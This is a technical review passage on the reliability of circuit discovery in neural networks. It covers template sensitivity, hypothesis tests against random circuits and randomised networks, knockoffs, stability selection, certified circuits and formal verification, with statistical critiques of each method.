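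In one case, the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" was tested on "The teachers the parent". The circuits for the two prompts had a Jaccard index of 0.13. On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong form, but the first prompt's circuit gave the wrong form a probability 0.22 higher than the right one.

Wu and colleagues conclude that models use redundant algorithms for one task, and that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of templates is unlimited. But their agreement templates differ in more than wording. In "The teachers the parent", the noun that determines the verb is the last word, so the model already has it at the position where it predicts the verb. In the sentence about the senators, the noun comes earlier, so attention heads have to move its information to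 that position. This extra step, rather than redundant algorithms, may explain some of the difference between circuits.

Other evidence on wording is mixed:

- *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also found that IOI circuits for single prompts form groups. In GPT-2, they depend mainly on the order of the names, and in Pythia on the surface wording.
- *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied models that rate text. Rewording the instruction changed the circuits about as much as resampling the data did. Renaming the prompt's field labels as well reduced the overlap by another 10 to 25 percentage points.
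- *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that two prompting styles for the same task shared 73% of a particular type of attention head on average. Sharing heads is a weaker requirement than sharing edges.
- *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested circuits on other variants of the task they came from. Of 136 pairs of variants, only seven failed in both directions.

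A circuit can therefore look different for each template and still work on most of them. Méloux and colleagues found an overlap of 0.80 for paraphrases, which is also compatible with a template effect. If half the prompts in every dataset use one edge and the other half use another, both edges have a stable average effect and enter the circuit each time, even though no prompt uses both.

A possible remedy is to train models with very few nonzero weights, which tends to make circuits smaller. Wu and colleagues tested such models on two coding tasks and found no clear benefit. When the task was to choose the right closing quotation mark, circuits for different templates had an average Jaccard index of 0.37 in an ordinary model and 0.31 in a sparse model with a similar test loss. When the task was to choose between "else" and "elif", the average was 0.39 in both models.

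Circuit faithfulness also varies between prompts, but Wu and colleagues attribute the most extreme scores to the fact that the metric divides by the full model's effect. If the full model's effect on one prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.03, the circuit scores 3 instead of the ideal 1, although the effects differ by only 0.02. They recommend adding up the effects over all prompts before dividing.

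### Stable circuits that are not specific to a task

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which found component circuits to be consistent across examples but not specific to a task, and neuron circuits to be the reverse, covers six tasks, from addition to science questions, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, a circuit consisted of the top 10% of components (heads and whole MLPs) or the top 10% of MLP neurons. The task's circuit then contained everything that appeared in at least half of the examples. These are the results for EAP-IG:

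| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covers | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

RelP gave the same pattern, and circuits made of sparse features in one model behaved like neuron circuits.

The consistency of component circuits is less impressive because many of their components are MLPs. One of the Gemma 2 models has 234 components, including 26 MLPs, so the top 10% is about 23 components. In the two Gemma models, MLPs made up more than 93% of the circuit. Any two sets of 22 MLPs out of 26 must share at least 18, whatever the tasks. MLPs are also common in the other models' circuits, and they probably perform general computation that every task needs.

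For the same reason, a high Jaccard index between runs is weak evidence that a circuit explains a particular task. Changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. EAP-IG's component circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an index of only 0.23.

Each neuron circuit describes a single example, so sampling noise cannot explain the circuits' low consistency. Different examples may really use different neurons, as expected if different science questions require different facts. The scores could also be poor approximations, or many neurons could have nearly equal effects.

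### Which differences more data would reduce

More prompts reduce only one of the four sources of disagreement.

| Source | With unlimited prompts of the same kind | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | It disappears, except for edges exactly at the cut-off | Nothing else needed |
| Approximation error | The scores settle on values that differ from the real effects | Patching edges exactly, or a better approximation |
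| Real differences between prompts | The search settles on one circuit for the whole mixture | Searching each template separately |
| Non-identifiability | The search may settle on one of several equally good circuits | Interventions that separate the candidates, or reporting all of them |

A search can return the same circuit every time and still be wrong or miss other valid circuits. Overlap measured at a single sample size also can't show whether circuits differ because of sampling noise or redundancy in the model. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) applied a version of ACDC to image classifiers, using 128 images per class. Circuits for the same class from different samples had Jaccard indices of 0.6 to 0.8, which they interpret as redundancy in the model. With 128 images, sampling noise could produce similar figures.

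Repeating the search at several sample sizes would help distinguish these explanations. A researcher could draw separate sets of 100, 400 and 1,600 prompts from one template, with each fourfold increase halving the standard error. If the overlap between circuits rises towards 1 as the sets grow, most of the disagreement was sampling noise. Running exact patching and EAP-IG on the same prompts would isolate the approximation error. Comparing templates at the largest sample size would show the real differences between prompts.

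How much the remaining changes in a circuit matter depends on how the circuit is used. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to choose directions in a model's activations for steering its behaviour. Circuits found from two different samples of examples had Jaccard indices of 0.58 to 0.77, but the resulting directions were nearly the same, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97. Averaging over many features made the directions insensitive to individual edges, but an explanation that names particular edges would still be affected when those edges change.

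## Tests of circuits against random circuits and random networks

Even a stable circuit may be no better than others of its size, and the same search might find an equally good circuit in a network that never learned the task. To check this, researchers have used three kinds of null, which are ways to generate the results they would expect if the finding were meaningless.

| What the researcher randomises | What a clear difference from the null rules out | What remains open |
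|---|---|---|
| The choice of edges, in the same model | Any circuit of this size would do as well | Whether each edge belongs |
| The model's weights, with the same search method | The method finds equally good explanations in networks that lack the mechanism | Whether each edge belongs, and whether other circuits fit too |
| A synthetic copy of each feature | The feature only looks important by chance or because it resembles other features | Whether the model uses the feature |

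### Five tests of a finished circuit

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) presents the first full set of such tests for circuits, three strict and two more lenient.

The equivalence test compares the circuit's score with the full model's on each prompt. If the two are interchangeable, each should score higher about half the time. The null hypothesis is that the circuit scores higher on 40% to 60% of prompts, and the test statistic is the distance between the observed share and 50%.

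The independence test removes the circuit and scores the rest of the model. The null hypothesis is that these scores are unrelated to the full model's scores on the same prompts, as they should be if the circuit alone performs the task. The test measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which also detects nonlinear relationships. Shuffling one list of scores many times shows how large the HSIC gets when there is no relationship.

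The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. It needs some known unnecessary edges for comparison, so Shi and colleagues create them:

1. Add a random path from input to output to the circuit, with at least one new edge.
2. Remove one of the new edges and record the average absolute change in the score.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, or 10,000 times for the two circuits in GPT-2 small, to get a reference distribution.
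4. Remove one of the circuit's own edges and count how many of the reference changes are smaller than the change it causes.

The null hypothesis is that the edge has a larger effect than at least 90% of the reference edges. Rejecting it means the edge is unnecessary. The significance level is Bonferroni-corrected because the test runs once per edge.

The two lenient tests use 100 random circuits, each built by adding random paths from input to output until it reaches a chosen size. The null hypothesis of the sufficiency test is that the circuit beats fewer than 90% of random circuits at matching the full model's behaviour. To reject this hypothesis at the 5% level, the circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100. The partial necessity test uses the same procedure to test whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one.

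### Results for six circuits

Shi and colleagues tested the two Tracr circuits and four circuits from earlier research. One of the four is for induction, the task of continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

| Circuit | Equivalence: share of prompts on which the circuit beats the model | Independence: p-value | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" and list reversal (both compiled) | Identical to the model: pass | 1.00: pass | Pass |
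| Induction | 3%: fail | 0.67: pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | 10%: fail | 0.01: fail | Unclear |
| IOI | 24%: fail | 0.01: fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | 7%: fail | Below 0.001: fail | Fail |

For all three tests, a pass means that the data did not reject the null. One caption in the paper gives the opposite meaning, but this reading fits the text and the p-values. The equivalence test does not really apply to the compiled circuits, since neither the circuit nor the model ever outperforms the other. The main results count the Python circuit as minimal, which contradicts an appendix reporting that fewer than half of its edges stand out from the reference edges.

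The failures on minimality are substantial. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, starting with the least important, with little loss of faithfulness. Because these circuits served as answer keys for automated methods, unnecessary edges affect those methods' error counts. If half of the 262 edges in the Greater-Than circuit are unnecessary, as few as about 60 of ACDC's 194 omissions may be real errors.

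All four circuits did better on sufficiency. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were closer to the full model than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the other two were closer than random circuits with 30%. This test is easier to pass than it seems. If a task needs 50 particular edges and a random circuit includes each of the model's edges with 90% probability, the circuit will contain all 50 only about 0.5% of the time.

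Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random edges from outside it. When the random edges could come from anywhere in the model, removing the Python circuit did not do clearly more damage. Removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit even did more damage than removing every edge in the model, but only when edges were replaced with corrupted values rather than zeros. Replacing every edge with its corrupted value is the same as running the corrupted prompt, whereas replacing only the circuit mixes two prompts, which may push the output further from the original. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

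### Which errors the strict tests limit

In the minimality test, the null hypothesis is that the edge is necessary. The Bonferroni correction therefore limits the chance of wrongly calling any necessary edge unnecessary. It does not limit how many unnecessary edges stay in the circuit, and it makes them slightly harder to detect. An unnecessary edge with an effect typical of the reference edges would land in their top 10% one time in ten. A circuit of 1,041 unnecessary edges would therefore keep more than 100 of them, however many reference edges the researcher used.

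To limit spurious edges, a researcher would have to test the reverse null hypothesis, that an edge is no more important than a reference edge, and report only the edges for which they can reject it. With 10,000 reference edges, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001. A Bonferroni correction for 1,041 edges requires a p-value of about 0.00005 or less, so no edge could pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at an FDR of 10% could report edges if at least two had the smallest possible p-value. Either way, the test would need prompts that were not used to find the circuit.

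The result also depends on the reference edges. In the Python model, the reference edges all had effects close to zero, so an edge could pass with only a tiny effect. Shi and colleagues counted that circuit as minimal, but they could remove a few of its edges without any loss.

A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests unless they reject it, and they are less likely to reject it when there is less data. With 20 prompts, the equivalence test rejects only if the circuit wins on at most 3 or at least 17 of them. A circuit that wins on 20% of prompts in the long run would pass about 59% of the time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the power of these two tests. The induction circuit's p-value of 0.67 is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the model contains nothing relevant to the task.

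A circuit can also fail these tests without having a serious flaw. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores by how much, so a circuit that scores negligibly below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half passes. The independence test can detect a relationship that has nothing to do with the circuit. For example, almost any ending is valid after a start year of 1702, so both the full model and a damaged one are likely to score well. Few endings are valid after 1790, so the two models' scores could rise and fall together even if the damaged model ignores the start year.

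### How to choose random circuits

Random baselines have become common in newer circuit research. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compares circuits in four models with random sets of edges. Each circuit beat the random edges by 86 to 94 percentage points at the size where it first reached 85% faithfulness. Random edges that do not form complete paths are even easier to beat than the random paths of Shi and colleagues, because they may transmit nothing from input to output.

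A single random draw can be unrepresentative. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) disabled random attention heads in Pythia 1B, with the same number per layer as in the set under study. In the first draw, the outcome measure rose from a baseline of 4% to 36%. Eight more draws averaged 8% and ranged from under 1% to 28%, so the first was an outlier. In OLMo 1B, the first draw was typical.

The comparison can also fail because of the values that replace the removed components. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) kept a selected set of heads and replaced the output of all others. With one type of replacement value, a random set of heads scored −0.83, an empty set scored −0.82, and the selected heads did no better. These values were so far from the heads' normal outputs that the later layers received inputs unlike any they had processed before. With more typical values, the final set of 189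 heads scored about +0.9 and a random set scored −0.64.

### Running the same search on a random network

Random circuits are also easy to beat because nobody optimised them. ACDC keeps the edges that help on the prompts it searches with, so its circuit should outperform a random one on those prompts even if there is no real mechanism to find. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* reduces this advantage by testing its heads on new prompts. A more direct solution is to run the whole search on a network that lacks the mechanism.

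Conmy and colleagues created what they call a reset network by permuting the head dimension of each layer's query, key and value matrices in the two-layer induction model, as well as the bias terms of any MLPs. This destroys the model's ability to do the task but preserves features such as the average size of the activations in each layer. They then searched the reset network for a circuit that reproduced the output of the original, trained network. Since the reset network cannot do the task, any success would come from the search itself, which has many subgraphs to choose from. A graph with 305 edges has about 10⁹² subgraphs.

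Every method did much better on the trained network than on the reset one. But two of the alternatives to ACDC, Subnetwork Probing (which learns a mask by gradient descent) and HISP (which ranks heads by a gradient-based score), could also partly fit the reset network when patching with zeros. Subnetwork Probing also did so to some extent with corrupted values. Conmy and colleagues take this as a sign that these two methods are more prone to finding circuits that do not exist.

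The test could be useless if the goal were to reproduce the random network's own output, because a random network may give nearly the same predictions for every prompt. Even an empty circuit would then reproduce them almost perfectly.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this kind of comparison into a formal test:

1. Run the method on the trained network and compute a statistic T for how well the explanation fits.
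2. Create B randomised networks, run the same method on each and compute the same statistic.
3. Calculate the p-value as

p = (1 + number of randomised networks with a statistic of at least T) / (B + 1).

If three of 100 randomised networks do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the trained network as one of the 101 networks, which would be interchangeable if the null hypothesis were true. Without this correction, a p-value could be zero, which overstates the evidence. Shi and colleagues omit it in their independence test and list one p-value as 0.000.

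The test is valid for any number of randomised networks B, but the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), or about 0.048 for 20 networks and 0.0099 for 100. Running ACDC on 20 networks would take about 200 GPU-hours at roughly ten GPU-hours per circuit, the average in Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments. Testing each of 32,000 edges this way with a Bonferroni correction would take 640,000 randomised networks, so in practice the method can only test a circuit as a whole.

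Some quantities can be compared with chance without simulation. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) measures how well the directions one component writes to in the residual stream match those another component reads from. If one side were rotated at random, the average squared match would be exactly 1/d, where d is the width of the stream (768 in GPT-2 small). The variance also has an exact formula, so each of the model's hundreds of millions of possible connections gets its own standardised score. But 70% to 89% of pairs of heads differ clearly from chance, which is far too many for this test to pick out a circuit. The scores also describe only the connections the weights allow, and don't show which ones the model uses for a task.

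### Findings that survive a correction for multiple tests

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the salmon error in BERT, an older language model, using random weights. It runs 300 film reviews through the network and tests whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlate with the reviews' sentiment. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level, as expected from so many tests. Each was weak, and according to the paper they would probably not survive a correction for multiple testing.

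In the same experiment, a probe (a simple classifier trained on the random network's activations) predicted sentiment better than chance. Random weights scramble the words of a review but do not erase them, so the activations still differ between reviews that contain "terrible" and reviews that do not. This relationship is real, and more data would only make its p-value smaller. Correcting for the number of tests therefore cannot prevent the mistaken conclusion that the network computes sentiment, but comparing the trained network with random ones can.

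The paper ran three such comparisons, each with 100 randomised networks:

| What the probe predicts | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | BERT | Every layer is much better | No layer is significantly better, though later layers come closer |
| Part of speech of each word | BERT | Every layer is better | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
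| Location of a place from its name | Pythia-160m | Every layer is much better | The final layers are clearly better |

The third experiment kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and about 38% could still be recovered after all the random layers. Comparing the trained network with this one measures what the trained layers add to the embeddings. If the embeddings had also been randomised, the comparison would have measured the combined contribution of both. Other null networks reset a single block of layers or use a checkpoint from early in training, and each isolates a different part of what the model learned.

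Information can be present even when a test result is not significant. Many of BERT's layers contain information about parts of speech, but so do random layers, because much of it is already in the word embeddings.

Studies of sparse autoencoders show how much the choice of measure matters. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that these features can get similar automated interpretability scores whether the transformer is trained or random. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for features directly in a model's activations, had a clearer result. It found none of its 175 target features in randomised Qwen and Gemma models, and 11 in randomised Mistral 7B. It used only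 one random seed, so it cannot show how much these counts vary.

### Knockoffs: a synthetic copy for every feature

Randomised networks give one p-value for a whole explanation. Knockoffs can instead limit the false discovery rate among individual features by giving each feature a synthetic copy to compete with. The most flexible version, model-X knockoffs, works as follows:

1. Record the features on many inputs, along with a response such as a label.
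2. Generate a copy of each feature without looking at the response. Swapping any features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all features and copies unchanged.
3. Fit one model that predicts the response from the originals and copies together. Measure the importance of each.
4. For each feature, calculate W, the importance of the original minus that of its copy.
5. Find the smallest threshold t for which

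(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

and report the features with W of at least t. Here q is the target FDR.

If a feature provides no information about the response beyond what the other features provide, it is indistinguishable from its copy, and W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many irrelevant features have strongly positive ones. With 50 features above t and 4 below −t, the ratio is (1 + 4)/50, which just meets a target of 10%. Because of the added 1, the procedure at this target reports either no features or at least ten, so it can't be used for very small circuits.

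The guarantee makes no assumption about how the features relate to the response, but it requires knowing the joint distribution of the features. In practice, researchers estimate this distribution and often treat it as Gaussian. A knockoff copy then has the same covariance with every other feature as the original does, but its covariance with the original is lower than the original's variance. *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (Liao, Shi and Xie, 2026) uses copies of this kind to select a network's input variables. Two other studies apply knockoffs to a network's internal parts.

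In *NeuCEPT*, Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022) looked for the neurons behind an image classifier's predictions, using the activations of one layer as features and the network's own output for a class as the response. Target FDRs ranged from 2% to 10% for a small digit classifier but from 20% to 60% for a larger network, which made the guarantee for the larger network weak. They also ran the procedure 50 times to get more stable results, but the standard guarantee covers a single run.

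To check the method, Vu and colleagues trained a network to recognise all ten digits, then retrained it to separate even from odd. The selected neurons' activations matched the original digits best when grouped into five clusters, the number of digits in each class. In most tests, protecting the selected neurons from added noise preserved accuracy better than protecting neurons chosen by other methods.

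*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to the 512 most active of 32,768 features from a sparse autoencoder for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, it selected 129 of the 512 features.

Knockoffs limit false discoveries but do not guarantee finding every relevant feature, so they do not support the study's conclusion that the other 75% of the features carry no relevant signal. The Gaussian assumption is also doubtful, because sparse features are often exactly zero. One of the top ten features was active on only 5% of sentences, and a Gaussian copy cannot reproduce that pattern. Vu and colleagues cite simulations in which the FDR rarely exceeded its target even with a rough covariance estimate, but those results may not extend to features this far from Gaussian.

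A more basic limitation is that the response variable was a human label. A feature can help predict whether a review is positive even if the model never uses it, and Enkhbayar acknowledges that association with the label does not imply causal importance. Using the network's own output as the response, as in *NeuCEPT*, comes closer to testing causation. The output is a fixed function of the whole layer, so if a neuron still helps predict it once all the others are known, that neuron must affect it. This argument requires the complete layer and accurate copies. The converse is false, because two neurons that always have the same value both look irrelevant even if the output depends on them.

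Knockoffs are harder to use for edges because when one attention head feeds ten later components, all ten edges carry the same value. Recorded activations may show that the head matters, but only intervening on individual edges can show which of the ten components use its output.

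## Methods that attach a guarantee to each edge or circuit

Some edges appear in almost every circuit, even when the circuits change from one sample of prompts to the next. Several methods score each edge by this stability, and some provide a guarantee about the high-scoring edges. Another approach uses formal verification to prove that a circuit matches the model over a continuous range of inputs. Of these methods, only stability selection bounds the number of spurious edges, but its bound relies on an assumption that circuits probably violate.

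### Rerunning the search on halves of the data

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed a procedure that works with almost any search method:

1. Choose half of the data at random and run the search on it.
2. Repeat this about 100 times with different random halves.
3. Keep every edge that the search selected in at least a share π of the runs.

Let p be the number of candidate edges and q the average number selected per run (here q is a count, not a target FDR). Under two assumptions, the number V of spurious edges among those kept satisfies

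E(V) ≤ q² / ( (2π − 1) · p ).

With 32,000 edges, 500 selected per run and π = 0.9, the bound is 250,000 / 25,600, or about ten spurious edges. If 200 edges pass, that is about 5% of the circuit. Keeping the chance of any spurious edge below 5% would require a much smaller circuit, because each run could select only about 36 edges and on average at most 40 could pass.

The square in the formula comes from splitting the data into two halves. Suppose a spurious edge has at most a q/p chance of being selected in each half, which is 1.6% here. The halves are independent, so the chance that it is selected in both is at most 0.024%. An edge selected in 90% of the halves must be selected in both halves of at least 80% of the splits. By Markov's inequality, the probability of that is at most 0.024% / 0.8, or about 0.03%. Multiplying by 32,000 edges gives a bound of about ten on the expected number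 of spurious edges selected.

One of the two assumptions is that the search does no worse than random guessing, which is easy to accept. The other is that the selections of spurious edges are exchangeable, meaning that relabelling these edges would not change the probability of any pattern of selections. This requires every spurious edge to be equally likely to be selected. Meinshausen and Bühlmann call this assumption "perhaps stronger than one would wish".

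Exchangeability is implausible for circuits. An edge with an effect just below the stated minimum is far more likely to be selected than one with no effect, and edges that carry the same head's output tend to be selected together. Approximation errors also repeat in every half of the data. If EAP overestimates 50 particular edges so badly that it selects them in every run, along with 450 real ones, the search does far better than guessing. But all 50 spurious edges pass, which is five times as many as the bound allows.

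Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that the bound worked well in their numerical examples. In one check, they set the threshold to allow at most 30 wrong edges among the 12,720 possible edges between 160 genes, then shuffled each gene's measurements so that no real connections remained. The method reported very few edges or none. However, shuffling also made the genes independent of each other, which makes the selections nearly exchangeable, so this check provides little evidence about how the bound performs when the exchangeability assumption fails.

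Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed both assumptions by changing what the bound counts. They draw the halves in complementary pairs and limit the number of selected edges that have a low probability of selection in a single run. In the example, the method would keep at most about ten edges whose selection probability is 1.6% or less. The bound limits only how many edges are selected by chance, so it does not cover the 50 overestimated edges, which have a selection probability of 100%.

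*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists multiple-testing frameworks for validating circuits among the things statisticians could still develop. The nearest practical relative of stability selection in circuit research has no error bound. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, computed EAP-IG scores on ten bootstrap samples. On IOI in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of the edges with non-negligible scores were positive in some samples and negative in others. They kept an edge only if the interval

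average ± 1.96 · σ / √10

lay entirely beyond a threshold, where σ is the standard deviation of the edge's ten scores.

This is not a 95% confidence interval for the edge's true average score. The spread between bootstrap samples already measures the uncertainty from the limited number of prompts, so dividing it by √10 makes the interval about three times too narrow. It would contain the true average less than half the time. With 1,000 bootstrap samples instead of ten, it would contain the true average only about 5% of the time, because the interval shrinks without any new prompts.

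The filter was still useful for finding helpful edges. On the validation data, it improved CPR, which is higher for circuits that perform well, in all six model-task combinations. But it worsened CMD, which measures the distance from the full model's behaviour, in four of them.

### Varying the settings instead of the data

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, adapts stability selection to a different source of instability, the researcher's choice of pruning thresholds. The method starts with a feature graph of the kind that Circuit Tracer draws for a single prompt. It prunes this graph under several combinations of a node threshold and an edge threshold. An edge's score is the share of settings under which it survives:

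- **Core** edges survive under every setting.
- **Contingent** edges survive under at least half of the settings, but not all.
- **Noise** edges survive under fewer than half.

The settings must not be nested, because if each setting keeps everything that the stricter ones keep, the core is just the graph from the strictest setting. Parekh avoids this by combining a strict node threshold with a loose edge threshold and vice versa. With nine such settings, the core differed from all nine graphs on 42 of 50 prompts in Gemma-2-2B and on all 20 prompts in Llama-3.2-1B.

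The reported split into 625 core edges, about 6,200 contingent edges and 73% noise comes from three nested settings, so it only reflects where the three thresholds fell. The core is about one-fortieth the size of the union of the three graphs.

Parekh also tested whether the core affects the model's output. On 20 prompts, patching in the core features' values from a prompt with a different answer shifted the output towards that answer by 19.4 logits on average. The shift was 6.8 for the same number of random features and 1.6 for features matched on influence. The core as a whole therefore affects the output, but an edge's stability only weakly predicts the effect of removing that edge (rank correlation 0.29).

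Parekh scores each edge by the fraction of settings in which it survives. He compares this score to a posterior inclusion probability, the probability that an edge belongs in the circuit given the data, but states that it is not a posterior over all pruning strategies and has no formal false discovery rate (FDR) guarantee. The score also depends on which settings the researcher tries. An edge that survives five of nine settings scores 0.56 and is labeled contingent. Adding two strict settings that remove it lowers its score to 0.45 and changes its label to noise, although the model and prompt are unchanged.

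The bound for stability selection does not apply either. Parekh attributes this to the fixed, non-exchangeable set of settings. A more basic reason is that the bound relies on two independent halves of the data rarely producing the same error, while all of the pruned graphs in CIRCUS come from the same scores on the same prompt. If each of 32,000 spurious edges had a 1.6% chance of scoring high enough to survive every setting, about 500 of them would enter the core, however many settings the researcher tried.

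### Voting after random deletions

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, go back to varying the data and derive a guarantee about what happens when someone edits the dataset. Their method works with any search algorithm:

1. Delete each example from the dataset independently with probability d.
2. Run the search on what is left, and record which components it selects.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
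4. Certify a component as "in" if a statistical test shows that its selection probability exceeds a threshold τ, and as "out" if its probability of being left out exceeds τ. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

The tests use a Bonferroni correction, so the probability of any mistake about these selection probabilities is at most 0.1%. This bound covers the error from using 1,000 random deletions instead of all possible ones. It does not establish whether a component has an effect in the model.

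The certificate holds for up to r edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example and

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log d, rounded down.

Edits can change the result of a run only if at least one edited example remains after the random deletion. The deletion removes all r of them with probability dʳ, so the edits can change a selection probability by at most 1 − dʳ. A component whose selection probability starts above τ stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − dʳ) is at least 0.5, and solving for r gives the radius formula. For image classifiers, the paper uses τ = 0.95 and d = 0.6, which gives a radius of one edit.

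According to the theorem, every certified decision stays the same on the edited dataset, but the proof establishes this only for the majority vote. Suppose a search selects a neuron unless one mislabelled image is in the data. On a dataset without that image, the neuron gets 100% of the votes and is certified as "in". If a single edit swaps the image in, it survives deletion 40% of the time, so the neuron's share of the votes falls to 60%. That is still a majority, but it is below 95%, so the method abstains and the neuron drops out of the circuit. The theorem also does not cover components on which the method originally abstained, so these can enter the circuit after an edit.

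In the main experiment, Anani and colleagues searched for circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in ResNet-101, an image classifier, using 50 images per class. At their best size, the certified circuits classified 95% of the images correctly with 34% of the network's channels. The same search without certification reached 83% with 70% of the channels. A simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs did worse than certification, so the strict threshold helped beyond averaging. For the "digital watch" class, the certified neurons responded to watch faces, while many of the neurons on which the method abstained responded to hands and wrists.

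The accuracy figures need careful interpretation because each circuit is tested only on images of its own class. A network that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100% on crocodiles. This may help explain why the circuits beat the full model, which gets 78% on ImageNet. On a set of images chosen to fool classifiers, the full model gets only 7%, while the certified circuits get 94%.

Certified circuits were also nearly identical across random seeds, with an average Jaccard index of 0.973 over 40 runs for each of the 100 classes. However, all runs for a class used the same 50 images and differed only in the random deletions. With 1,000 deletions per run, a selection probability near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.007, so high overlap is expected. This overlap does not show that 50 new images would give the same circuit.

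Anani and colleagues applied the method to EAP-IG on GPT-2 small. For Greater-Than, the certified and uncertified circuits both had perfect accuracy, but the certified one used about 1% of the edges instead of 4%. Its certified radius was 50 edits, which requires deleting 99% of the prompts in each run. With 100 prompts, an average of one remains, and about 37% of the runs have none. The threshold allows only 10% dissenting votes, so the certificate depends on what the search returns when it has no data.

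The certificate also does not rule out an arbitrary choice that the search repeats in every run. With a fixed removal order, ACDC always keeps the same head of the OR gate, so the method would certify that head as "in" and the other as "out" even though the two are interchangeable.

### Proofs over continuous ranges

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves properties of the circuit's behaviour rather than its stability. It uses neural network verifiers, which are programs that prove a statement holds for every input in a continuous range, find a counterexample, or run out of time. To compare a circuit with its model, the method joins the two into one network and uses the verifier to check whether their outputs can differ by more than a tolerance δ.

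They prove two kinds of agreement:

- **Input robustness:** the circuit stays within δ of the model for every input in a small range around the chosen examples, with fixed values for the patched components.
- **Patching robustness:** the circuit stays within δ of the model on the chosen examples, whatever values the patched components take, provided that some input in the range would produce those values.

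Like ACDC, the search removes components one at a time, as long as the circuit still passes a test. The standard version tests the circuit only on the sampled inputs, while the provable version requires the verifier to confirm that it passes over the whole input range, so every circuit it returns is robust by construction. The table compares the two versions for input robustness.

| Task | Components in the model | Robust circuits, standard search | Average size, standard search | Average size, provable search | Average time, provable search |
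|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 47% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 10% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The standard search took less than a second. Its circuits matched the model on the sampled images, but most failed somewhere in the range of altered images, even though the alterations were almost invisible. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found by patching with zeros or average values passed the check for patching robustness.

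These are the strongest guarantees about circuit behaviour among the methods here, but they cover small regions. Each circuit in the table was verified around three images, and the proof does not extend to other images of the same class. In language models, prompts consist of discrete tokens, so a small region around one prompt's embeddings may contain no other prompt. The proof would then not cover even a paraphrase.

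The models are also far smaller than GPT-2 small. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification remains limited for state-of-the-art models, and they expect their method to scale as verifiers improve.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four senses in which a circuit can be minimal. Their example has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. Component v₁ carries x₂, v₂ and v₃ each carry x₁, v₄ and v₅ each carry x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ is always 0. The output is the XOR of all six, which simplifies to x₂. A circuit passes if the XOR of its components equals x₂ for every input.

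| Type | Requirement for a circuit that passes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components makes it fail | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component makes it fail | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components makes it fail | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No circuit with fewer components passes | v₁ |

The locally minimal circuit shows how testing components one at a time can miss a smaller circuit that works. Removing v₂ or v₃ alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves v₁, which works by itself. A search that repeats its passes until no single component can be removed without breaking the circuit guarantees only local minimality, and ACDC's single pass does not guarantee even that.

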